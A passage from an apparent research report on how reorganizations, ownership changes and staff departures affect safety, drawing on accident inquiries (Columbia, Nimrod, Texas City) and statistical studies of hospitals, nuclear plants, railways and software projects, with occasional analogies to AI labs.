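A much more recent change also contributed. Boeing had traditionally relied on experienced engineers in Huntington Beach, California, to predict damage from debris. It finished transferring this work to Houston in January 2003, and Columbia's last flight was the first without the California team's direct involvement. The Houston engineer who ran the prediction program had used it only twice before. He doubted whether it could be applied to foam about 400 times the volume of anything in its tests, but he did not consult the California team.

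The program predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. The engineers assessing the strike discounted the result, partly because the program usually overestimated damage. More experienced people might have worried more and pressed harder for photographs. But the fatal hole was in the wing's leading edge, which is not made of those tiles, so a better tile analysis alone would not have found it. An evaluator who inherits an unfamiliar test during a training run could face much the same problem as the Houston engineer.

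The board's evidence also supports a different explanation. NASA had grown used to foam strikes over 22 years, starting well before the cuts, and the board described NASA's culture as a force that survives reorganizations. A 1994 outside review found that the early staff reductions came mainly from efficiencies and did not significantly affect the program. By early 2000, however, NASA's leaders accepted that the cuts had gone too far and had begun planning to hire again.

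### Nimrod XV230, 2006

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refueling in midair. All 14 people on board died. In *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, a chapter of the official review, Haddon-Cave (2009) traced the organizational causes to a 1998 defense review.

In 2000 Britain's Ministry of Defence merged the logistics organizations of the army, navy and air force. The new organization's chief set a target of cutting costs by 20% within about five years. Around 100 project teams took charge of different kinds of equipment, with fewer layers of management above them. The ministry also abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the air force, and the flight safety inspectorate and full airworthiness audits disappeared.

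The Nimrod team had to produce a safety case for its aircraft during this upheaval. The team's leader was also cutting costs, restructuring the team's work, supporting two wars and keeping 30-year-old aircraft flying past their planned retirement. Haddon-Cave found that the leader and a colleague gave the safety case too little attention, and that it missed the risks that led to the fire. They also had less supervision to catch their mistakes. The leader said he felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed a tier of senior officers from the chain responsible for airworthiness.

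The ministry had taken some precautions for the merger. Senior administrators from the old organizations stayed for the first year, and each service kept a senior officer in the new organization. But more restructuring and job cuts followed in 2002, 2004 and 2005, and by 2006 the ministry was planning another merger. It would have been hard for any precaution designed for a single transition to work through so many changes.

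Haddon-Cave's starting date is open to question. In July 1998 an airworthiness team warned about low staffing and declining experience in the Nimrod force, and officials dismissed its concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The warning shows that the danger was visible, but also that the fleet was under strain before most of the reorganizations began. A website critical of the review, *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, accuses Haddon-Cave of ignoring evidence of earlier decline.

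RUSI's *Two major reports on UK defence acquisition, two contrasting visions of reform* contrasted Haddon-Cave's diagnosis of "change fatigue" with the Gray report, another official review of the period, which called for extensive changes to the logistics organization's successor. Both could be right, since a badly designed organization may need to change even when its staff are exhausted by change.

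### Accidents soon after a reorganization

In September 1992, five workers died at the British chemical company Hickson & Welch in fires that started while staff were cleaning unstable sludge out of a vessel. *Organisational Change* (Braben and Morris, 2019) reports that a recent reorganization had given the job to an inexperienced team, and that the senior manager above it had little time to help.

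A 1998 restructuring at the Tokaimura nuclear fuel plant in Japan increased a special crew's workload and introduced night shifts. The crew then lost its most experienced member to a health problem. *Organisational Change Management* (Tait and Whitehead, 2017) attributes the health problem to the new working conditions. On September 30, 1999, the remaining members, under pressure to finish quickly, poured too much uranium solution into a tank and set off a nuclear chain reaction. Three workers developed acute radiation syndrome.

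BP reorganized its Gulf of Mexico drilling staff shortly before the blowout that destroyed the Deepwater Horizon rig and killed 11 people on April 20, 2010. After the change, engineers and operations staff reported to different managers. The presidential commission on the spill found that three days before the blowout, the manager in charge of operations at the well emailed his superior to ask what authority he still had. The email is good evidence of confusion, but it does not show that clearer authority would have prevented the disaster.

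### Temporary and lasting failures

Most of the changes in the four detailed cases began at least five years before the accident, so the risk they created was mainly end-state risk. The changes that began closer to the accident suggest more of a role for transition risk.

| Accident | Change | Time before accident | Main kind of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hickson & Welch | Inexperienced team under a busy manager | Recent | Transition |
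| Longford | Engineers off site, fewer supervisors | 5–6 years | End-state |
| Tokaimura | More work, night shifts, loss of an experienced worker | 1 year | Both |
| Columbia | Smaller workforce, dependent safety staff | About 7 years, with cuts continuing | End-state |
| Columbia | New team for damage predictions | Under a month | Transition |
| Texas City | No central safety group, one control-room operator instead of two | About 6 years | End-state |
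| Texas City | Repeated changes of managers and departments | 1–4 years | Transition |
| Nimrod | Repeated restructuring, less supervision | Up to 8 years | Both |
| Deepwater Horizon | Separate managers for engineering and operations | Weeks | Transition |

By 1998 nobody at Longford was still adjusting to the engineers' departure. If Esso had watched the plant closely for six months after the move and seen no accidents, it could easily have concluded that the change was safe, because the missing expertise mattered only when something unusual happened.

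The distinction between the two kinds of risk does not hold in the Nimrod case and holds only partly at Texas City. If each reorganization begins before people have settled into the last one, the overload and confusion that should be temporary become permanent.

### The trouble with starting from accidents

Investigators work backward from a disaster, so they never see the reorganizations that ended well. This makes it hard to judge how much a skipped safeguard mattered. In a 2002 survey cited by the Chemical Safety Board, only 44% of chemical processing companies covered organizational change in their procedures for managing change. The rest lacked a safeguard whose absence would look serious after an explosion, but most of them presumably never had a disaster like Texas City. Esso and BP look somewhat worse because they broke their own rules, but nobody knows how many other companies did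 the same without consequences.

The further back investigators look from an accident, the more likely they are to find a reorganization by chance. Suppose a company reorganizes at random, once every three years on average, with no effect on safety. An investigator who looks back six years from an accident will still find at least one reorganization about 86% of the time, compared with about 3% for one who looks back only a month. A change just before an accident is therefore harder to dismiss as coincidence, although an organization as large as NASA probably changes something every month.

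Hindsight also makes the path to an accident look more obvious than it was. A NASA review in 1994–95 concluded that the agency could remove another 5,900 shuttle workers without compromising safety. That conclusion might still look reasonable if Columbia had landed safely.

Documents written before an accident are the best protection against hindsight bias. O'Connor resigned seven years before Columbia broke up. At Texas City, a supervisor emailed managers in November 2004 to say that the three units needed two operators. Neither knew that an accident would follow, so hindsight cannot explain their concerns. But investigators rarely search the files of plants that had no accident, where they might find similar warnings.

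The Texas City investigators deliberately took a similar perspective to the Columbia board's, according to EHS Today's *Anatomy of a Tragedy*. The two inquiries' agreement that organizational causes matter is therefore weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

The Columbia board also looked at successful programs, including the US Navy's reactor program, which had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. That program protects its institutional memory by keeping its director for at least eight years and recording the reasons for every technical requirement. The board also praised SUBSAFE, a submarine safety program that the Navy created two months after losing the submarine Thresher in 1963. SUBSAFE changed oversight by having a separate organization check compliance, so the board's evidence includes a reorganization that it thought had made people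 safer. But the board chose these programs because they had good records. To measure how much reorganizing changes the incident rate, researchers need statistical studies that include uneventful cases.

### What the inquiries do establish

The Texas City accident shows how merging two jobs can leave an operator with no spare capacity when a plant behaves unexpectedly. At NASA, the safety staff kept their titles and much of their formal role but lost the independence that would have helped them challenge managers. In the Nimrod case, managers neglected a safety analysis because they were busy carrying out a reorganization. The same problems of overload, weakened vetoes and distraction could affect an AI lab, though the inquiries don't show how often they would lead to an incident there.

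The inquiries are most reliable about whether people used the safeguards they had, because that is usually on record. Esso did not assess the engineers' move. Boeing let a new team handle its first flight without having the old team check its work. At Texas City, the 2001 assessment of the control room also recommended that managers consider requiring an additional supervisor on shift for planned startups and shutdowns. They were supposed to resolve the recommendation by December 21, 2001, but it was still open when the Chemical Safety Board published its report in 2007, two years after the explosion.

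## Measured effects of mergers, ownership changes and restructuring

Researchers have done statistical studies that include uneventful reorganizations at hospitals, nuclear plants, railways and software projects, but not yet at AI labs. Most examined a change of owner, which usually affects more than safety work. A new owner may bring different managers, budgets and staffing levels, and a study of the sale measures their combined effects.

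### How the comparisons work

A hospital's infection rate can rise after a sale for reasons that have nothing to do with the sale. Researchers therefore often compare the change at reorganized hospitals with the change at similar hospitals over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences:

estimated effect = (after − before, reorganized) − (after − before, not reorganized)

*Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes* (Kannan, Bruch and Song, 2023) used this method to study American hospitals bought by private equity firms, which are investment companies that typically put a lot of debt on a business when they buy it and often resell it within three to seven years. Infections after certain operations rose from 10.8 to 21.6 per 10,000 hospitalizations at the purchased hospitals and fell from 17.5 to 12.6 at the comparison hospitals. The difference between these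 changes (+10.8 and −4.9) gives an estimated effect of 15.7 extra infections per 10,000 hospitalizations. Adjusting for differences between patients made it 16.0, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well) from −2.3 to 34.2. The estimated increase is large, but there were so few operations that chance could explain it.

The method assumes that without the sale, both groups would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can't observe this directly, but they can check whether the two groups were changing at the same rate before the sale. If buyers prefer hospitals that are already improving, an analyst who skips this check will attribute to the sale improvement that would have happened anyway.

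### Hospital mergers

The largest of these merger studies, *Changes in Quality of Care after Hospital Mergers and Acquisitions* (Beaulieu, Dafny and colleagues, 2020), found no sign that mergers increased patient deaths on average. It compared 246 American hospitals acquired between 2009 and 2013 with 1,986 that kept their owners. By the third year after acquisition, the share of patients who died within 30 days of admission had changed by −0.03 percentage points relative to the comparison group (95% confidence interval −0.20 to 0.14). About 6.5% of patients died, so the upper end of that interval is a relative increase of only about 2%. Readmissions did not change significantly either.

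Patient satisfaction scores at acquired hospitals fell by 0.17 standard deviations (0.07 to 0.26), enough to move a typical hospital from the 50th percentile to the 41st. The decline continued over four years, so it looks more like a lasting effect of the acquisition than a temporary effect of the transition. It was concentrated among hospitals whose buyers already had poor scores. Hospitals acquired by buyers with good scores did not show a matching improvement, which suggests that a strong organization does not automatically raise the standards of one it absorbs.

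The study also found that acquired hospitals improved by 0.22 standard deviations on a set of recommended treatment steps, but almost all of that improvement happened before they were acquired. Researchers check earlier trends because a simple before-and-after comparison would have made these mergers look beneficial.

The main weakness of the mortality result is that it is an average. If some mergers raised mortality and others lowered it, the effects could cancel out. Hospitals also choose whether to merge, and those that do may differ from the rest in ways that don't show up in earlier trends.

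### Private equity purchases

Kannan and colleagues found clearer harm in preventable complications, including falls, infections and blood clots that patients acquired in the hospital. They compared 51 hospitals that private equity firms had bought with 259 matched hospitals, using records of 4.8 million stays covered by Medicare, the American public insurance program mainly for people over 65.

After the purchases, complications rose by 4.6 per 10,000 stays (2.0 to 7.2) relative to the comparison group, a 25.4% increase, from about 18 to about 23. Falls rose by 27.3%, and bloodstream infections from central lines, which are tubes placed in large veins, rose by 37.7%.

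The increase in central line infections probably understates how much more dangerous each line became, because the rate divides infections by all hospital stays and the purchased hospitals were placing 16.2% fewer lines. By a rough calculation, infections per line rose by about 64%. An AI lab that divides incidents by all model runs could similarly misjudge the risk of giving a model tools if only some of those runs included them.

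Sicker patients are an unlikely explanation, because the purchased hospitals' patients were slightly younger than before and fewer were poor enough to qualify for Medicaid. More thorough record-keeping could raise the count, but hospitals have a financial reason to avoid recording these complications, because Medicare pays less to hospitals that perform badly. The strongest reason to doubt that the purchases caused the increase is that private equity firms do not choose hospitals at random. Complication rates at the purchased and comparison hospitals had moved in parallel before the purchases, which makes it less likely that the buyers picked hospitals already in decline but does not rule it out.

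Kannan and colleagues suggest staffing cuts as one possible cause. Other research has found that private equity firms reduce staffing at hospitals they buy, and that these complications are sensitive to the number and mix of nurses. Kannan and colleagues did not measure staffing at the 51 hospitals in their study, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

The effect of private equity ownership varies by setting. *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations* (Dixit, Philips and colleagues, 2026) found no clinically meaningful change in hospitalizations among Medicare patients after private equity firms bought their primary care practices, and a modest decrease in emergency visits. The patient mix did not change either. Hospitalizations are a cruder measure of care at a primary care practice than falls are of care on a hospital ward, so the practices could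 have become somewhat worse without this study detecting it.

### Why death rates can mislead

Several studies report that fewer patients died after a hospital changed owners. Some of those improvements may be real, but a hospital can also lower its death rate by treating healthier patients or by sending the sickest ones elsewhere.

At the hospitals in Kannan's study, the in-hospital death rate fell by 0.2 percentage points relative to the comparison group, but the difference was no longer significant 30 days after discharge. Transfers to other acute care hospitals rose by 12.2% over the same period, and a death after a transfer is not counted as a death at the first hospital.

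*Association Between Hospital Private Equity Acquisition and Outcomes of Acute Medical Conditions* (Cerullo, Yang and colleagues, 2022) found a benefit that lasted longer. Among heart attack patients, deaths within 30 days were 1.4 percentage points lower after private equity purchases, so transfers alone are a less likely explanation. Kannan and colleagues suggest that the hospitals may have been admitting healthier patients. The purchases made no significant difference to patients with the other four conditions, and a benefit for only one condition out of five is more likely to be due to chance than a benefit for all five.

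*The Impact of Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions on Maternal Health* (Jiao, 2025) offers more evidence that a new owner can change whom a hospital treats. After private equity firms bought 66 hospitals, the share of births there covered by Medicaid fell by 12% relative to 290 matched hospitals.

*Quality of Care Before and After Mergers and Acquisitions of Rural Hospitals* (Jiang, Fingar and colleagues, 2021) compared 172 merged rural hospitals with 266 that stayed independent. Deaths in the hospital from heart attacks, heart failure, strokes and pneumonia fell more at the merged hospitals. Better care could explain this, but the merged hospitals may also have sent more of their most serious cases to larger partners. Those transfers might be good for patients, but they would not mean that the rural hospitals themselves had become safer.

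The most encouraging case is a hospital merger in which the buyer fully combined clinical care and operations. In *Quality and Safety Outcomes of a Hospital Merger Following a Full Integration*, Wang, Arnold and colleagues (2022) followed 181,252 patients and found that mortality at the acquired hospital had fallen by the end of the three-year program, even after adjusting for patient differences. A deep reorganization can therefore coincide with better safety, but a single hospital is weak evidence that full integration was the reason.

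### The missing year

Kannan's and Beaulieu's studies both reasonably exclude the year in which the hospital changed hands, because that year falls partly before and partly after the sale. But as a result, two of the strongest studies here provide almost no evidence about transition risk.

Beaulieu's reassuring mortality result does not rule out a dangerous few months in the middle of each merger. If a hospital's complication rate doubled for three months while staff learned new procedures and then returned to normal, the estimated effect would be zero as long as those months fell within the excluded year.

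### Nuclear plants under new owners

Around 2000, American utilities sold about half the country's nuclear reactors to independent companies. The utilities had charged regulated prices that covered their costs, while the new owners sold electricity at market prices, with no guarantee of covering theirs. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared reactors that were sold with those that were not, and found that safety improved at the sold reactors. In an article for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) reported fewer fires, serious enforcement actions and "initiating events" (unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction), as well as lower radiation exposure for workers. The reactors also generated considerably more electricity after the sales, so problems fell even though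 there was more opportunity for them to occur.

Hausman described the estimates as noisy because such events are rare. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods of this line of research. The effect on initiating events became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply. Neither analysis shows the feared deterioration, but an improvement that depends on two years of data is weak evidence that the sales made reactors safer.

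Hausman attributes the absence of harm to how profitable a running reactor is. Fuel and other running costs are lower than at fossil-fuel plants, so every day offline costs the owner a lot of money, and a safety problem can keep a reactor offline for months. Unlike utilities with guaranteed prices, the new owners therefore had a financial reason to improve maintenance.

Hausman acknowledges that this reasoning has limits. It depends on a regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant, because limited liability means the owner would not pay the full cost of a catastrophe. It may also fail at a plant that is about to close, where the owner has little future profit to protect. Hausman also could not measure the risk of a catastrophe, and instead assumed that plants with fewer minor events are less likely to have a disaster.

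### British rail after privatization

From 1994 the British government split the national railway, British Rail, into about 100 organizations and privatized them. The breakup is a test of whether dividing responsibility between organizations always makes accidents more common.

*Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain* (Evans, 2007) used the railway's own record before privatization as a baseline, because there was no second British railway to compare it with. Accidents per train-kilometer had been falling for 27 years before privatization, and Evans extended those trends to 2003. Every class of accident was less frequent after privatization than those trends would have given.

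Deaths in collisions and derailments were the exception. They were higher than expected because of one severe collision at Ladbroke Grove in London in 1999. When a single event accounts for a large share of deaths, the number of accidents and the number of deaths can move in opposite directions. The number of accidents is usually the steadier measure of how often safeguards fail, but it counts a disaster the same as a minor accident.

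Evans's comparison assumes that British Rail's progress would have continued at the same pace. The comparison is too favorable to privatization if new equipment was about to speed up that progress anyway, and too unfavorable if the easy improvements had already been made.

Evans estimated that the lives of about 150 people had probably been saved compared with what would have happened if the earlier trends had continued, according to BBC News' *Rail 'safer' after privatisation* (2007). Because the toll from collisions and derailments was higher, most of these people were presumably spared other kinds of accident. The rail analyst Christian Wolmar objected that privatization had contributed to crashes, including one at Hatfield. Both could be right, because a reorganization can cause some accidents and prevent a larger number.

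Evans (2020), in *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways*, found that 2019 was the twelfth consecutive year without a fatal collision, derailment or overrun. This cannot be credited to privatization, because so much else had changed by then. But this record makes it less likely that the 1994 reorganization left behind a slow-acting danger like the one Esso created at Longford by moving its engineers.

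### Software projects

Software is the closest of these fields to AI development, and its records are unusually detailed. Companies record every change to their code and who made it, so researchers can relate defects to the structure of the organization that wrote the software.

In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (2008), Nagappan, Murphy and Basili examined 3,404 binaries, the compiled files that make up Microsoft's Windows Vista operating system, and recorded which ones failed in the six months after release. For each binary they calculated eight organizational measures, including how many engineers had edited it, how many of those had since left the company, and the level of the lowest-ranking manager whose staff had made at least three quarters of the edits.

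The researchers built a statistical model from organizational measures for two thirds of the binaries and tested it on the rest, repeating this with 50 random splits. The model identified 84% of the failure-prone binaries, and about 86% of the binaries it flagged were failure-prone. Models based on code complexity or the amount of code changed did worse on both measures.

This result concerns how Microsoft had divided the work, not the effect of changing that division. The approach also did less well when *Merits of Organizational Metrics in Defect Prediction* (Caglayan, Turhan and colleagues, 2015) repeated the analysis on part of a large database product. It caught 73% of the defective pieces of code, and 66% of the pieces it flagged were defective. Only four of the measures proved useful, and the number of bugs found before release was a better predictor than all of them together. The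 study could not test the effect of departures because no developer left during the period.

Audris Mockus came closer to studying reorganization itself in a 2010 paper on a large software project at the telecommunications company Avaya. *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software* (Aranda, 2011) summarizes the results. Code was more likely to have customer-reported defects if developers had worked on it close to an organizational change, or if colleagues had recently left. Newcomers did not seem to increase defects, perhaps because they began with simple tasks. Technical complexity was the main driver, but the organizational measures explained over 20% of the variation in how defect-prone the code was. This figure measures correlation, so it doesn't show that reorganization caused a fifth of the defects.

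The Avaya project is also the closest of these cases to a study of downsizing, because layoffs were common there at the time. In *Organizational Volatility and Post-release Defects*, Donadelli, Zhu and Rigby (2015) applied a similar model to Google's Chrome browser, whose team was growing rapidly. Contrary to their expectations, both departures and arrivals were associated with fewer defects after they adjusted for the number of developers who shared each part of the code. Layoffs may well have different consequences from resignations on a growing team, but the two studies also measured some things differently, so the layoffs may not explain the different results.

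### Predicting defects and causing them

A measure can predict defects well even if changing it would prevent none. A hypothetical company has 100 difficult components, of which 40% fail, and 100 easy ones, of which 10% fail. Managers assign large teams to 80 of the difficult components and 20 of the easy ones, and team size has no effect on failure.

| Team | Difficult components | Easy components | Failures | Failure rate |
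|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 80 | 20 | 32 + 2 = 34 | 34% |
| Small | 20 | 80 | 8 + 8 = 16 | 16% |

Components with large teams fail twice as often, so team size is a useful warning sign. But halving those teams would not change the number of failures, because the difficulty of the components causes them.

One measure can predict defects better than another without being a more important cause of them. *Change Bursts as Defect Predictors* (2010) reports that rapid series of edits to the same code predicted Windows Vista's defects better than organizational structure did. Poor organization could have caused those bursts, if several teams kept overwriting each other's work. The bursts would then predict defects better because they came later in the causal chain, and reorganizing the teams would still be the way to reduce defects.

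Mockus's finding about recent changes is more informative than a snapshot of Vista's structure because it accounts for timing. But executives often reorganize a project because it is already in trouble, in which case its defects would have risen anyway. A stronger study would follow components through a reorganization and compare them with components whose teams were not reorganized.

A lab can make some decisions by predicting where faults are likely, without knowing what causes them. For example, when choosing which monitoring tools to retest, it could start with those whose developers have left or whose ownership is split between departments.

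### What separates harmful changes from harmless ones

| Study | Change | Direction and size | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaulieu and colleagues | Hospital mergers | No significant change in deaths or readmissions; patient experience down 0.17 standard deviations | High for the average effect; omits the year of the merger |
| Kannan and colleagues | Private equity purchases of hospitals | Complications up 25% (about 11% to 40%) | Fairly high; omits the year of purchase |
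| Dixit and colleagues | Private equity purchases of primary care practices | No meaningful change in hospitalizations | Fairly high, but a crude outcome |
| Jiang and colleagues | Rural hospital mergers | Larger fall in deaths in the hospital | Moderate; transfers may contribute |
| Wang and colleagues | One fully integrated merger | Fall in deaths | Low; one hospital |
| Hausman; Lei and Tsai | Sale of nuclear reactors | Fewer safety events, or little change | Moderate; size disputed |
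| Evans | Rail privatization | Fewer accidents than the earlier trend predicted | Moderate; no comparison railway |
| Mockus, in Aranda | Reorganization and departures at Avaya | More defects | Fairly low for cause; one project |
| Donadelli and colleagues | Departures and arrivals at Chrome | Fewer defects | Fairly low for cause; one project |
| Nagappan and colleagues | None; structure of the Vista teams | Identified 84% of failure-prone binaries | High for prediction, low for cause |

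Reorganization has no single typical effect on safety in these studies. When other researchers retested the results for nuclear plants, Vista and Avaya, all three came out weaker or reversed. Applying any single percentage from the table to an AI lab would be unwise.

Staffing cuts are the most plausible explanation for the harmful cases. They would fit the complications at private equity hospitals, the contrast between Avaya and Chrome, and the overloaded control room at Texas City. But none of the studies compared owners who cut staff with otherwise similar owners who did not, so staffing cuts have not been established as the cause.

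Private equity firms and the reactors' new owners both had a profit motive, so that motive alone cannot explain the difference in safety results. They stood to lose different amounts from a safety failure. An unsafe reactor may stop earning altogether, whereas a hospital with too many infections loses some of its Medicare payments and stays open. A private equity firm may also have sold the hospital before the longer-term costs arrive. An AI lab's losses depend on the type of failure. A breach that forces it to pause training is expensive, but skipping an evaluation saves time and may cost nothing if nobody notices.

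Regulation probably helped at the nuclear plants, where an outside body could order a shutdown. But regulation alone is not enough, since American hospitals are also heavily regulated and complications still rose after private equity purchases. The difference may be whether the regulator can detect a decline early and stop the activity. At OpenAI, the chief executive has the final say on releases, so the board or an outside body would have to provide that check.

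The evidence on the speed of change is the weakest. Wang and colleagues studied a merger that went well and took three years to integrate, but accidents also fell after the breakup of British Rail, which was far more sweeping. No study in the table compares a fast and a slow version of the same change. Speed would probably matter most during the transition, which the best hospital studies leave out.

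## Measured effects of losing leaders and experienced staff

The best studies of hospital mergers leave out the year of the merger, when transition risk should be highest. Research on departures fills part of that gap because payroll records show the month each nurse or doctor left, so researchers can look for harm within weeks. The evidence on leaders is thinner, partly because a hospital has hundreds of nurses but only one chief executive.

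### Nursing homes that keep changing administrators

*Administrator Turnover and Quality of Care in Nursing Homes* combined a survey of 420 American nursing homes with inspection data from 1999. Turnover among administrators, who manage a home's daily operations, averaged 43% a year. Homes with higher turnover were more likely to have an above-average share of residents with catheters, pressure ulcers or prescriptions for psychoactive drugs. Pressure ulcers, which form when someone lies too long in one position, are a fair sign of neglected care. High turnover was also associated with more deficiencies (failings recorded by government inspectors) at chain homes and with more use of restraints at independent homes.

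A study of homes in Iowa also linked high administrator turnover to more deficiencies and found that turnover mattered more than a home's size or location, according to I Advance Senior Care's *Administrator turnover affects quality*.

Associations like these do not establish whether the departures or the problems came first. Suppose inspectors visit 100 homes and 40 do badly. Owners then replace the administrator at 20 of those 40 homes and at 6 of the other 60. Of the 26 homes with a new administrator, 20 (77%) had a bad inspection, compared with 20 of the other 74 (27%). A researcher would find a strong link between turnover and poor care even though no departure had harmed anyone. The changes of plant manager at the Texas City refinery are open to the same doubt, because the refinery was already dangerous.

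Outside pressure can also drive leaders out. *External threats and nursing home administrator turnover* (Angelelli, Gifford and colleagues, 2001) describes how new federal rules for nursing homes in 1987 had that effect in New York State. The share of homes that employed three or more administrators within a year rose from 5% in 1986 to 10% in 1990, then fell to 4% by 1997. Half of the administrators hired just after the rules came in lasted less than a year. New rules may also lead inspectors to find more deficiencies, so turnover and deficiencies could rise together without either causing the other.

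### Chief executives of hospitals

Janke, Propper and Sadun (2018), in *The Impact of CEOs in the Public Sector*, avoided some of these problems by following chief executives of English public hospitals as they changed jobs. An effective chief executive should tend to improve performance at each hospital he or she runs. They also ran a difference-in-differences comparison using matched hospitals. They found little evidence that individual chief executives affected hospital performance across many measures, including clinical outcomes. The repeated assignment of good leaders to the weakest hospitals, which would make those leaders look ineffective, did not explain the result.

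The size of the organization may explain this. English public hospitals have 4,500 employees on average, according to the researchers' summary for VoxEU, which also cites studies finding that managers of schools and other small public organizations affect results. A head of safety at an AI lab runs a fairly small group, so in this respect the job is more like a school principal's than a hospital chief's. Even a lab's chief executive may have more direct influence than a hospital's, because OpenAI's chief executive personally decides whether to release a model, while a hospital's does not decide how to treat each patient.

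The study also compares individual chief executives with one another, so if every change of leader caused two bad months, regardless of who left or arrived, it could easily miss the effect.

A new leader can also make an organization safer. When Paul O'Neill became chief executive of the aluminum producer Alcoa in 1987, he made worker safety his first priority. He expected the head of each business unit to report any injury to him within a day, along with a plan to prevent another. Alcoa's injury rate fell steeply while he was in charge. Injuries were also falling across American industry for much of that time, so he probably did not cause the whole decline. Preventing burns and falls is also a different task from preventing a rare disaster. But the reporting rule plausibly caused some of the improvement, because it gave the chief executive information that managers might otherwise have kept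 to themselves.

### When nurses and senior doctors leave

*Nurse and doctor turnover and patient outcomes in NHS acute trusts* (Moscelli, Mello and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of staff departures. It covers all 148 general hospital organizations (acute trusts) in England's National Health Service and links the payroll records of 236,000 nurses and 41,800 senior doctors to the outcomes of 8.1 million patients between April 2010 and March 2019.

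The researchers compared each trust with itself. For example, if an unusually large number of nurses left a trust in February, they checked whether patients admitted in March were more likely to die within 30 days than those admitted in other months of the same year. This removes the effect of anything that stays constant at a trust for a year, such as poor management or a budget deficit. They also adjusted for the season, patients' age and illnesses, and the number of nurses and doctors employed. Adjusting for staff numbers matters because departures could do harm simply by leaving a ward short of people.

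Nurse turnover averaged 2.35% a month. A rise of one standard deviation, or about 20 more nurses leaving a typical trust, was associated with an increase of 0.035 percentage points in the share of patients who died (95% confidence interval 0.024 to 0.045). That share averaged 2.69%, so the relative increase was 1.3%. If the departures caused the increase, a trust with an average number of admissions would have between one and two extra deaths that month. For senior doctors, a rise of one standard deviation, or about seven more departures, was associated with an increase of 0.014 percentage points (0.005 to 0.024), a relative increase of 0.5%.

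The paper also gives much larger figures, including an 8.89% increase for nurses, but they come from an arithmetic error. The calculation uses 239 extra deaths per 100,000 admissions, but 239 is the total for the whole country. The correct rate is 35 per 100,000.

The extra deaths were among emergency patients. For patients with planned admissions, the researchers found no significant link between turnover and either deaths or readmissions. These patients rarely die, so a small effect on their death rate would be hard to detect. Still, it makes sense that losing experienced staff would matter most when a patient arrives unexpectedly and those on duty have to work out what is wrong. The equivalent at an AI lab would be a kind of alert that nobody has seen before.

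When the researchers averaged nurse turnover over the previous nine months instead of one, its association with deaths nearly doubled, and it weakened again at twelve months. This would fit a transition risk that builds while departures continue and then fades, although the estimates are too rough to show how long it lasts.

For senior doctors, the association was significant only at trusts where few of them usually left. Moscelli and colleagues suggest that unexpected departures disrupt care more at trusts with stable staffing. If so, a lab whose safety team has barely changed for years may cope worse with three resignations than a lab that regularly loses safety staff.

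Moscelli and colleagues report associations and do not claim to have established cause. A sudden crisis on the wards could have driven nurses out and harmed patients a few weeks later, though the deaths themselves cannot have caused departures that came before them. Mergers are a less likely explanation, because adjusting for them hardly changed the results.

A study of American nursing homes found that those with staff turnover 10 percentage points higher had more inspection citations and worse scores on quality measures, according to RevCycleIntelligence's *High Nursing Home Staff Turnover Yields Poorer Care Quality*.

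### The July changeover

Researchers could rule out reverse causation if people left on a date unrelated to the organization's performance. American teaching hospitals come close to this. Every July, regardless of the hospitals' performance, their most experienced residents (doctors in training) leave and new medical graduates replace them. The number of doctors stays about the same, so any harm must come from lost experience or the disruption of so many people changing jobs at once, rather than from empty posts.

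Economists call this cohort turnover, which Robert Huckman, Hummy Song and Jason Barro define as the "planned simultaneous exit of a large number of experienced employees" and their replacement by a similar number of newcomers (quoted in Roberto, 2014, *Employee Turnover*). An earlier version of their paper, *Cohort Turnover and Productivity* (Huckman and Barro, 2005), found that patients at teaching hospitals stayed longer after the changeover, and that more patients at major teaching hospitals died. Priceonomics put the increases at about 2% for length of stay and 4% for the risk of death.

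In *July effect* (2011), Young and colleagues reviewed 39 studies of the yearly changeover of trainee doctors in hospitals, published between 1989 and 2010. The studies differed too much to combine into a single estimate. Many small studies found no difference, but the largest and best-designed ones found that deaths rose by 4% to 12%, according to PulmCCM's *Beware the Ides of July*. The American College of Physicians (2011) noted that hospital stays and operations also took longer.

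Some doctors doubt that the effect exists. Mark's *The July Effect That Wasn't* argues that the idea spread through teaching hospitals despite an early negative result, mostly because it felt obviously true. That is a good reason to distrust anecdotes about July, but a weaker objection to the review. Clinical Correlations' *Myth VS. Reality* points out that the higher-quality studies in the review were more likely to find an effect. If wishful analysis had created the effect, careful adjustment for patients' illnesses and the time of year should usually have shrunk it.

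The hospitals that depended most on residents had no significant rise in deaths in July, even though they had the most inexperienced doctors that month. Huckman and Barro examined whether closer supervision or more able residents could explain this, but described their analysis as preliminary. Supervision is a plausible explanation because the senior doctors stay when the residents change. A lab that replaces its evaluators and their managers in the same month would lose that protection.

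The estimated rise in deaths in July is several times the 1.3% in the English study. The two figures differ in country, staff and method, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that losing many people at once does more harm than losing them gradually.

### How quickly organizations forget

Economists have tried to measure institutional memory by treating know-how as a stock that builds up with practice and wears away over time:

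K(t) = r·K(t−1) + q(t−1)

K is the organization's accumulated know-how, r is the share of it that survives each month, and q is the experience gained during a month. Economists cannot observe K directly, so they record how much an organization has produced and estimate r by finding the value that best fits the changes in its productivity.

Small differences in r have large effects over a year. If a team gains no new experience, the share of its know-how left after 12 months is r to the 12th power, which is about 3% when r is 0.75 and about 54% when r is 0.95.

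The model also implies that an organization that forgets quickly has less experience to lose when people leave and recovers sooner. If a team gains the same experience every month, K eventually settles at q/(1 − r), where the team forgets as much as it learns. That is 4 months' worth of experience if r = 0.75 and 20 months' worth if r = 0.95. Suppose departures then cut K in half and the replacements learn at the usual rate. Six months later, the team with r = 0.75 still has 18% of the loss to make up, and the team with r = 0.95 has 74%.

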